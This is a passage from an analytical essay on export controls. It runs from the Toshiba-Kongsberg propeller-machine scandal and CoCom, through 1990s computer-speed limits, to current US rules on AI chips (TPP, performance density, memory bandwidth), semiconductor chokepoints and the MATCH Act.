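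The companies divided the business into five contracts in 1981. Under the first, C. Itoh would deliver four milling machines and provide parts and service for five years. Under the second, Kongsberg would sell Tekmashimport a numerical controller, the computer that guides the cutting tool. Under the third, Kongsberg would send controllers to Toshiba Machine for installation before shipment. The last two contracts gave Wako Koeki its finder's fees. The machines cost about $17 million in total, according to Merton in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

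The machine, the MBP-110, had nine axes, or directions in which it could move or turn the tool or the workpiece. A machine can cut more complicated curves when its computer controls more axes at once. CoCom's rules clearly covered the MBP-110, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model, which the rules allowed, to a civilian electric utility in Leningrad. The model on the application did not appear in the company's sales brochures. In Norway, according to Galeev and Sastry, the trade ministry recorded Kongsberg's equipment as spare parts for a civilian facility.

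No Japanese official noticed that the machines didn't match the licence. MITI alone handled export licensing. When the scandal broke, it had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules, while Norway had six licensing officials. Japanese newspapers later reported that a MITI employee may have advised the company how to get round the rules. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more propeller-making machines, each with five axes.

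Western intelligence apparently learned of this only in 1985. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager had threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid him, and had written to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sales from a series of clues. The public found out from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

It is still uncertain how much the machines helped Soviet submarines. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that NATO had been able to hear the boats from 200 miles away but could now hear them from only 10. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years. Other estimates started at $8 billion. Merton doubts the $30 billion figure, which rested mainly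 on a claim that the US Navy would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

American officials at first blamed the nine-axis machines for the quieter Soviet submarines, but by June 1987 they thought the Soviet Union had used the five-axis machines for submarine propellers and the nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers. Soviet designers were also making submarines quieter by other means, so not all the improvement came from Toshiba and Kongsberg. Even so, a small fraction of the lowest estimate of the damage would have been many times what the companies earned.

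Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, although investigators had found no evidence that they knew of the sales. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Both countries began tightening their export laws and hiring more licensing staff.

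Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Many wanted to ban all the company's goods, and the Senate approved a ban of two to five years. But Toshiba employed about 4,000 Americans, and Apple, which depended on it for a printer, lobbied against the ban along with IBM, General Electric and other companies. The Reagan administration also opposed it, partly because other governments might do the same to American companies. The final law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, was milder. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and kept them and the Toshiba parent company out of US government contracts. It exempted some defence supplies, because the US military needed Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

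The Act also allowed the government to punish foreign companies for future violations of CoCom rules and to sue them for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. This might have deterred another violation like Toshiba's. But as Bown points out, heavier penalties also gave allied governments a reason to keep new products off the list.

Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviet Union down before, but it changed its mind after hearing that French companies were selling similar equipment. A supplier coalition can break down this way because once a company believes its competitors are cheating, it expects that refusing a sale will lose it money and protect nobody. The investigations after 1987 found that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain to sell the Soviet Union potentially dangerous equipment.

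### What American intelligence learned

By then the CIA knew that such deals were part of a large Soviet programme. Its deputy director, John McMahon, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. A Soviet engineer who had worked in the KGB's technology directorate supplied much of the later evidence, in documents code-named Farewell.

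The fullest public account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It does not name its authors, but Robert M. Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, suggested in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the recipient might find the report's "graphics and style familiar".

According to the 1985 account, the Soviet Union ran two programmes. In one, a military-industrial commission took requests from weapons designers, set aside money for each and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. Most requests were for documents or single pieces of equipment that engineers could study and copy. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers an estimated five years. A Soviet copy of Intel's 8080A microprocessor kept a version of the original part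 number.

The second programme bought machines in bulk for Soviet factories, often through Western middlemen. One middleman, the West German Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 companies. In 1983 he tried to ship seven advanced American computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. Over about ten years the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon thought this was largely why the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

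The most alarming claim was that Western technology benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year, virtually all of them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), it raised the technical level of 66 per cent of these projects and shortened or eliminated research stages in 27 per cent, but it led to new projects in only 5 per cent and changed the direction of only 2 per cent. Soviet managers supplied many of the underlying figures and had reason to exaggerate their savings.

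Export controls could have stopped only some of this. About 90 per cent of the 100,000 or so documents that the first programme acquired each year were unclassified, and many came from conferences and public databases. But the Soviet Union satisfied only about a third of its designers' requests in a typical year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that Western export controls, counterintelligence and industrial security were having some effect.

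### Whether it worked

CoCom did not prevent the Soviet Union from remaining a dangerous military rival for four decades, so it is more reasonable to judge it by how much it delayed Soviet weapons. Philip Hanson, who wrote a major study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was not a neutral judge of his own programme, and the CIA later found that the Soviet Union had been catching up in military chips faster than expected.

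Other analysts could not find an effect that large. Levin and colleagues report that even studies designed to measure the impact of export controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of one. In 1986 the CIA thought Soviet chipmakers were eight to nine years behind American ones, a much wider gap than the Pentagon had described a year earlier. The CIA judged that export controls were only "possibly" a cause and blamed Soviet production and management more.

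Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted and still fell behind, so the main cause must have been its own economy. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put those quotas at risk. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had developed something better. British exporters of chemical equipment had to rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned three times counterclockwise with both hands. Years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, a survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

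Galeev and Sastry accept that CoCom leaked badly but judge that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They also think the Soviet Union used its imports poorly. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. The two pairs of authors agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over how much credit CoCom deserves for an outcome that Soviet mismanagement also helped produce.

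If two-thirds of Soviet requests went unmet each year, the Soviet Union was not simply getting what it wanted and wasting it, which weakens Lind and Mastanduno's argument. Poor absorption and export controls could also reinforce each other. A buyer that has to smuggle a machine gets less training and fewer spare parts from the manufacturer, and a country that can't build the next machine itself has to smuggle that one too. The evidence fits a delay of a few years in electronics better than no effect or a decisive one. But it also suggests that the same controls would do less against a country that learns quickly from what it acquires.

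The United States could bear the cost of export controls. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by the National Academy of Sciences, estimated that they had directly cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, roughly 0.2 per cent of national output, and 188,000 jobs. If the controls had prevented one sale as damaging as the Pentagon thought Toshiba's was, they would have offset several years of such losses. The academy still recommended relaxing them. Despite the uproar over Toshiba, the 1988 Act created a process for removing many of the controls that the allies did not share.

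### Advantages that CoCom had

CoCom's members had little trade with the communist countries to lose. The Warsaw Pact countries never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of members' trade, and about 85 per cent of American trade with the Soviet Union was in farm goods that needed no export licence. The communist governments chose much of this separation themselves. Stalin had kept the Soviet Union and its allies out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, and China was also largely closed to Western trade. By contrast, China today is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

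In CoCom's early years, its European members also depended on American aid. They were still receiving Marshall Plan money when they negotiated the first lists, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that allowed strategic exports to the communist bloc. Bown thinks this dependence is why the early lists mostly reflected American wishes. By the 1980s the allies no longer needed the aid and had leading manufacturers of their own, and agreement was much harder to reach.

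The Soviet Union sold almost no advanced technology abroad, and Galeev and Sastry found that its computers rarely crossed a border even within the Eastern bloc. It therefore could not retaliate by withholding components that Western factories needed. China can, because it is deeply embedded in electronics supply chains and refines many of the minerals they use. Western Europe did want Soviet energy, and the allies openly defied the United States over it.

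Soviet forces were also stationed in the middle of Europe, which gave most members a reason to cooperate independent of Washington. CoCom still failed to prevent the Toshiba case and granted thousands of exceptions a year. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls on China will be harder to sustain, because they face the same pressures to expand, leak and divide the allies but lack most of these advantages.

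### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members dissolved it in 1994. Two years later a larger group of countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, not including China. Its founders were mainly worried about terrorism and about states such as Iran and North Korea, but it does not name any country as a target.

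Wassenaar's members agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and tell each other about certain sales. Each government decides for itself whether to approve an export, whereas under CoCom one member could stop another from selling a listed item. Changing the list still requires every member's consent, so Russia can keep new technologies off it. Russia has obstructed updates as its relations with the West have worsened, and has also used members' shared information for intelligence purposes.

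Some American analysts want a new CoCom for advanced technology. Marks argues that the United States should organise one with effective enforcement, because controls it imposes alone won't be enough. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They think a formal organisation would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and their largest customer, and that some might refuse to join. The United States has instead negotiated with a few important suppliers at a time. The machines that print the most advanced chips are on Wassenaar's list, but the arrangement doesn't oblige members to keep them from China.

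## Drawing the line by computing power

Selective control depends on officials being able to define the restricted items narrowly. They could do this for the machines that Toshiba sold by counting axes, but a processor has no comparable feature. The circuits that train an AI model multiply and add numbers, as those in a games console do, but faster. Officials therefore have to choose a speed and control any processor that exceeds it.

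An export control based on computing power needs a threshold low enough to cover the computers a rival's weapons programmes require, but high enough to exempt those that sellers couldn't keep from anybody. There may be no such threshold. The United States spent the 1990s looking for one for ordinary computers.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer sold to communist countries. It first lifted controls on some personal computers in January 1985. For the fastest machines, the United States and Japan, its main competitor, agreed to keep a list of about ten models by name. Manufacturers complained that the agreement's unpublished terms made licensing arbitrary (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995, *Building on the Basics*). In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical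 operations per second.

The limit for ordinary computers was far lower, at 12.5 MTOPS in the early 1990s. Washington Monthly equates that with a common office machine running on Intel's 486 chip. Even the supercomputer limit soon covered desktop equipment. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to lift the supercomputer limit because the company's products now exceeded it.

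McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the later increases in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it rose to 7,000 in 1996, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The limit grew nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about every year.

From 1996, military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit than civilian buyers. Sellers sometimes could not tell the two apart or did not try to. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers, and a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. The United States dropped the distinction in 2000.

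Outdated limits also wasted officials' time. A 1997 law required them to inspect exported computers above 2,000 MTOPS in these countries. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind, and some of the machines were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

### A test for a defensible threshold

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method that anyone could repeat. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can keep those countries from getting the computers.

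These conditions give a range for the threshold. The lower bound, L, is the speed of the fastest computer that the target can get anyway, either by making it or because the machine is too small, too common and sold through too many channels to control. The upper bound is the smallest amount of computing that any important military application above L needs. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the minimum needs of the various applications, the threshold T should satisfy

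L ≤ T ≤ the smallest Aᵢ that is greater than L.

A threshold below L burdens sellers without stopping anyone, and one above the upper bound leaves unprotected an application that the government could have protected. If no application needs more computing power than L, no threshold is defensible.

The researchers asked engineers and military specialists for the least powerful computer on which they could do their work. One cluster of applications, mostly research and development, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed about 10,000. The researchers put L, the lower limit for a workable threshold, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have been workable, and the Clinton administration chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in China and Russia.

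But Goodman and colleagues expected L to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. The range that justified the new limit would then disappear within about two years. The minimum computing power an application needs also tends to fall, because better software lets a slower computer do the same job. They so recommended a review at least every twelve months. They suspected that most military applications would be possible on uncontrollable computers by 2000, but they had only about three months for the study and called this a conjecture.

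### Linked machines

The test treated computers mostly as single machines, but by 2000 engineers could connect ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. *Export Controls* (2000), by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. One such cluster was in India, which was subject to the same limit as China.

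GAO called the system ineffective and also found MTOPS a poor measure of a single computer's performance. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. One computer could do twice as much work as another with the same rating.

Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. That difficulty probably caused some delay, but the limit still could not be effective when a university could exceed it with office computers.

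AI developers use clusters of chips, so a limit on single chips cannot cap the computing power of a whole data centre. It can only force buyers to use more chips, which adds cost and requires more electricity and wiring. The size of this burden depends on how far the limit is below the best chip's performance, and on whether sellers can offer chips that comply with the limit but perform almost as well.

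### TPP and performance density

The measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses for AI chips is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, as on manufacturers' data sheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers being processed. A chip that can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in either format, so a designer gains nothing by quoting one rather than the other.

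Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 exceeded the first threshold by 4 per cent and met the second exactly, so BIS presumably set the thresholds with that chip in mind.

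The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chipmaker could avoid it by designing a chip that met only one. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its computing speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the faster H100 and called that version the H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those the rule covered. It named no products, but the description fits the A800 and H800. Lind and Mastanduno cite an estimate that it takes three or more H800s to replace one H100, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's statement. They could both be right for different projects, because how much slow connections between chips reduce performance depends on the model and on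 how well engineers divide the work.

BIS dropped the condition on connections in October 2023 and added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Chips now fall under the strictest control if they have

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

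A second band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. When BIS introduced this band, sellers had to notify the agency before shipping such chips to China, and the agency could then require a licence. Mondaq (2023) calls this a "grey zone".

Density matters because of clustering. With a limit on TPP alone, a company could divide the H100's design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and sell all four. Each would have a quarter of the speed on a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19 and the sale would still need a licence. To escape both bands with a TPP just under 2,400, a chip needs an area of more than

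2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres.

That is close to the largest chip that current machines can print, so the seller has to use a nearly full-size chip to deliver about 15 per cent of an H100's speed. The rule still does not cover chips below 1,600, whatever their density. Ten of them would match an H100 on paper, but the buyer would have to connect all ten.

### Chips designed to fit

A company can design a chip to fall just within such a rule. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after October 2023, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications and applies both sets of limits to every chip, including the H20 and H200, which came out after the 2022 limits had been replaced.

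| Chip | Calculation of TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | Within the 2022 controls? | Within the 2023 controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
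| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how governments might supervise AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider the 2023 limits a success. They think the limits covered the relevant chips and that smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. That seems right for training large models, but it overlooks the H20, a legal workaround that was very good at running trained models.

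Gaming chips are also hard to regulate by computing power, because people buy them by the million and the best ones are good at AI. Computing power alone could not separate the dangerous chips from the harmless ones, so BIS also had to judge what the seller intended. It exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, provided the TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit, so the company made a slightly slower version for China. Aarne and Petrie think governments can safely exempt gaming chips, since large companies avoid them for legal and practical reasons and inspectors would notice a data centre full of them.

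### Why memory bandwidth became a criterion

TPP measures arithmetic. When a model writes an answer, however, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new word or piece of a word. For one user at a time, reading takes longer than arithmetic, and the speed limit is roughly

memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights.

If a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes, the H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 48 pieces of text a second. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and can produce at most about 57, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

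The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once and use them for everyone. Output is then limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers and two operations per weight, the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 pieces of text a second across all its users, and the H100 about 14,000. In practice, each conversation also takes up memory that the chip must keep rereading, which helps the H20.

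This kind of work became more important as developers built models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. Officials had in effect returned to the criticism GAO made of MTOPS 25 years earlier.

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then wrote memory bandwidth into the regulations. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if it has

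- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The bandwidth figure covers all the chip's working memory, wherever it is located. A designer who leaves out some of that memory must count its bandwidth as connection speed, which the applicant also has to report.

The H200, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits. The 2023 thresholds still determine whether a chip needs a licence. Whether the United States should sell H200s to China at all is a separate dispute.

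Numerical thresholds can also target specific chips without naming them. According to Mondaq, the chip tariff of January 2026 applies only to two narrow ranges of total processing performance (TPP) and bandwidth. The H200 falls in the middle of one range and the MI325X in the other.

### Fixed limits, moving limits and caps

A fixed threshold stays the same until officials change it. A trailing threshold moves automatically, for example by always allowing the chip that was the best in the world two years ago. A quantity cap limits the total computing power that a country may buy, regardless of the speed of each chip.

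Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 36,000 in the first year and improves by 50 per cent a year. Each year, American companies buy a million of the best chips, and Chinese companies can afford 500,000 of the best chips they are allowed to buy. The fixed limit allows chips with a TPP of up to 21,000, the trailing limit is two years behind the best American chip, and the cap is 10 billion TPP a year. Totals are in billions of TPP.

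| Year | Best chip | Best chip for China, fixed limit | Best chip for China, two-year gap | China's total, fixed limit | China's total, two-year gap | China's total, cap | American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 21,000 | 16,000 | 10.5 | 8 | 10 | 36 |
| 2 | 54,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 | 10.5 | 12 | 10 | 54 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 21,000 | 36,000 | 10.5 | 18 | 10 | 81 |
| 4 | 121,500 | 21,000 | 54,000 | 10.5 | 27 | 10 | 121.5 |

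Under the fixed limit, China's purchases fall from 29 per cent of America's to 9 per cent. The rule tightens as chips improve, without anyone having to change it. By the fourth year, though, the limit is about a sixth of the best chip's speed, and gaming cards and Chinese-made chips may well have passed it. In the terms of Goodman and colleagues, L would have overtaken T. Sellers then press for a higher limit, as they did throughout the 1990s.

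The two-year gap keeps the ratio at 22 per cent and avoids those arguments, but it also lets China's computing power more than triple. If a weapons programme needs a chip with a TPP of 36,000, the trailing limit allows its export in the third year, regardless of the consequences.

Only the cap limits how much a buyer with more money can get. If Chinese companies could afford a million chips a year instead of 500,000, their totals under the other two rules would double. But a cap allows sales of the best chips, about 82,000 of them in the fourth year, and a single developer could take them all. Officials would also have to count every sale, including those by companies in allied countries.

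American policy has used pieces of all three. In August 2000 officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000 MTOPS machine to be widely available within months. The limit therefore followed the mass market, but only because officials repeatedly decided to change it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and favoured some form of indexing. Lewis recalls in the CSIS essay that Commerce officials later spoke of keeping China "two generations behind" in processors, and thinks the attempt failed because companies make chips by the billion and buyers can substitute older ones. Companies make far fewer AI chips, so the first reason is weaker today, but buyers can still substitute older chips at some disadvantage.

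BIS has written one limit that rises on a schedule. A foundry can clear a chip from an unapproved designer if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, that figure rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An increase of a third is small compared with the progress of AI chips, so this limit will work almost like a fixed one.

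The January 2026 rule combines a fixed limit with a cap that sets China's allowance at half of American purchases. Once Americans stop buying an old chip, the allowance for it stops growing. The cap also discourages new designs like the A800, because a licensed chip with no American customers has an allowance of zero. The cap applies to each product separately, however, so every additional chip that qualifies brings its own allowance.

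### Better algorithms

Critics of all hardware limits point out that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount required halves every year, a model that takes 100,000 permitted chips in the first year takes 12,500 in the fourth. A fixed threshold would therefore block less and less.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the same discoveries usually help developers with more chips train even better models. A country with ten times the computing power stays ahead and can use its stronger models to defend itself against weaker ones. They conclude that governments need to control only the moving frontier and can stop controlling whatever falls behind it.

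This works if the aim is to preserve a lead and the methods spread to both sides, but less well if the danger starts at a fixed level of ability. Goodman and colleagues wrote that once a computer was fast enough to design the F-22 fighter, a rival with that computer could do the same work, however fast the newest American machines were. An AI model that could find serious flaws in military software would be a similar case, unless the country with more chips had already found and fixed those flaws.

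## Chokepoints and the states that hold them

A limit on chip speed achieves little if the buyer can order a faster chip from a country without one. American controls therefore depend on the other countries that can make advanced chips or the machines used to make them. Few countries can do either, because chip production runs through several chokepoints.

A stage of production is a chokepoint for China if only a few companies can supply it, a customer they cut off would need years to replace them, and a government with authority over them is willing to make them refuse to sell. A government that wants the sale as much as the company does has no leverage, even if the company has no competitors.

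### Lithography, fabrication, memory and design software

Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the finest patterns require, and it makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines too. A rival would also have to match its suppliers, such as the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so they pass all three tests. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, credits that refusal with China's continuing inability to make 5-nanometre chips at scale. (Smaller numbers of nanometres denote newer generations of chip technology.)

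The committee favours tighter controls, but its account of who supplies the main stages is fairly uncontroversial.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home of the suppliers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | No commercial machine |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC, which lags well behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, not yet in mass production when the committee reported in 2026 |
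| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, with a German parent for Siemens EDA | Empyrean, Primarius |

Design software is the weakest of the four chokepoints because a design team can keep using a program it already has, at least until the license key expires.

CoCom rarely had a chokepoint comparable to EUV lithography, since toolmakers in at least six member countries could supply the Soviet Union. China is also more vulnerable than the Soviet Union was because it needs every stage of production to make a leading AI chip, so the suppliers of a single stage can stop it if they all refuse to sell.

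Suppose that each of the three memory makers has a 90 per cent chance of staying out of the Chinese market, and that ASML does too. The chance that all three memory makers stay out is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. But China is free only if both stages open, so the chance that at least one stays closed is

1 − (0.27 × 0.10) = 97 per cent.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the companies' decisions as independent, though a serious dispute with Washington could change several of those decisions at once.

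### American law in place of allied consent

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control an item without the unanimous consent that CoCom required. BIS (2025) pointed out that advanced chip plants everywhere need American technology, software and tools. Since October 2022, the rule has therefore covered the advanced chips they make for China. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools apply to foreign-made goods in the same way.

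South Korea therefore never had to decide whether to deny China this memory. A chokepoint works only if a state is willing to use it, and the United States was willing to make that decision for Samsung and SK hynix.

Washington needs governments that didn't choose the policy to enforce it. Those governments run the customs offices and can demand company records, but they have less reason to look hard for violations of a foreign law. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, some governments in this position told their companies to disobey the US controls.

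American law also has gaps, and the strongest control in the system, the block on EUV sales to China, began with an ally's consent. During the first Trump administration, an EUV machine bound for China had too little American content for Washington to block it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, recounts how Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

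More recently, Washington has used its legal reach to encourage allies to write similar rules. The December 2024 rule on tools exempted shipments from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. Three months earlier, the Dutch had updated their own controls and taken over licensing for two ASML models that the United States had previously licensed.

### What the four governments have adopted

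The Netherlands extended its export controls in 2023 to cover the most advanced DUV lithography machines as well as EUV ones. That same year, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025.

South Korea has relied more on American rules. Samsung and SK hynix own large memory plants in China that need American tools. The companies used to have standing permission to bring the tools in, but they now have annual licences, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, so Washington can reconsider every year. Seoul therefore has a reason to cooperate with the United States, but it also has a reason not to provoke China, where the plants are.

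All these governments still allowed many chipmaking tools to be sold to China, and Chinese factories bought them. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In 2024 China spent $38 billion with five large toolmakers: ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Since three of the five are American, Washington can hardly blame the gap on its allies alone.

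### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon give the allies a deadline to adopt export controls equivalent to American ones. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban DUV lithography exports to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If allies missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies.

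The Senate version gives Washington 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. The House version gives 240 days and forbids officials from using a waiver to accept allied rules that have less practical effect.

The case for a countrywide ban is that tools are hard to control after delivery. Current rules allow many tools to go to some Chinese factories but not others. American officials checking where a tool ended up need Chinese permission, which can take months, and then inspect under escort. Chinese factories have also reportedly used spare parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines for advanced production. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years.

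amuse on X objects that the bill would weaken the president as a negotiator, by fixing in advance what an ally must give up and when. There is something to this, since the EUV ban and the Dutch licensing change both came out of negotiation. The likely reply is that years of negotiation also left most DUV machines on sale.

A ban on servicing could backfire in a different way. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* quotes a lithography specialist who expects a Chinese company would hire ASML's local staff, take the abandoned machines apart and learn from them. Congress has since softened the servicing provision. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. By then congressional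 leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century.

The Dutch government strongly opposes the US chip export control bill. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, naming the town where ASML is based. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and that European controls had no leakage. He may be right that no one is violating the European controls, but the bill's supporters mostly object to sales that those controls allow.

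### Country tiers and chip caps

The Biden administration had tried to manage friendly countries differently, with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, could buy advanced chips freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. Everyone else was in the middle tier, including Israel, the Gulf states, Ukraine and several EU members, such as Poland. Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* reported a quota of 50,000 advanced chips for each middle-tier country over the three years from 2025 to 2027.

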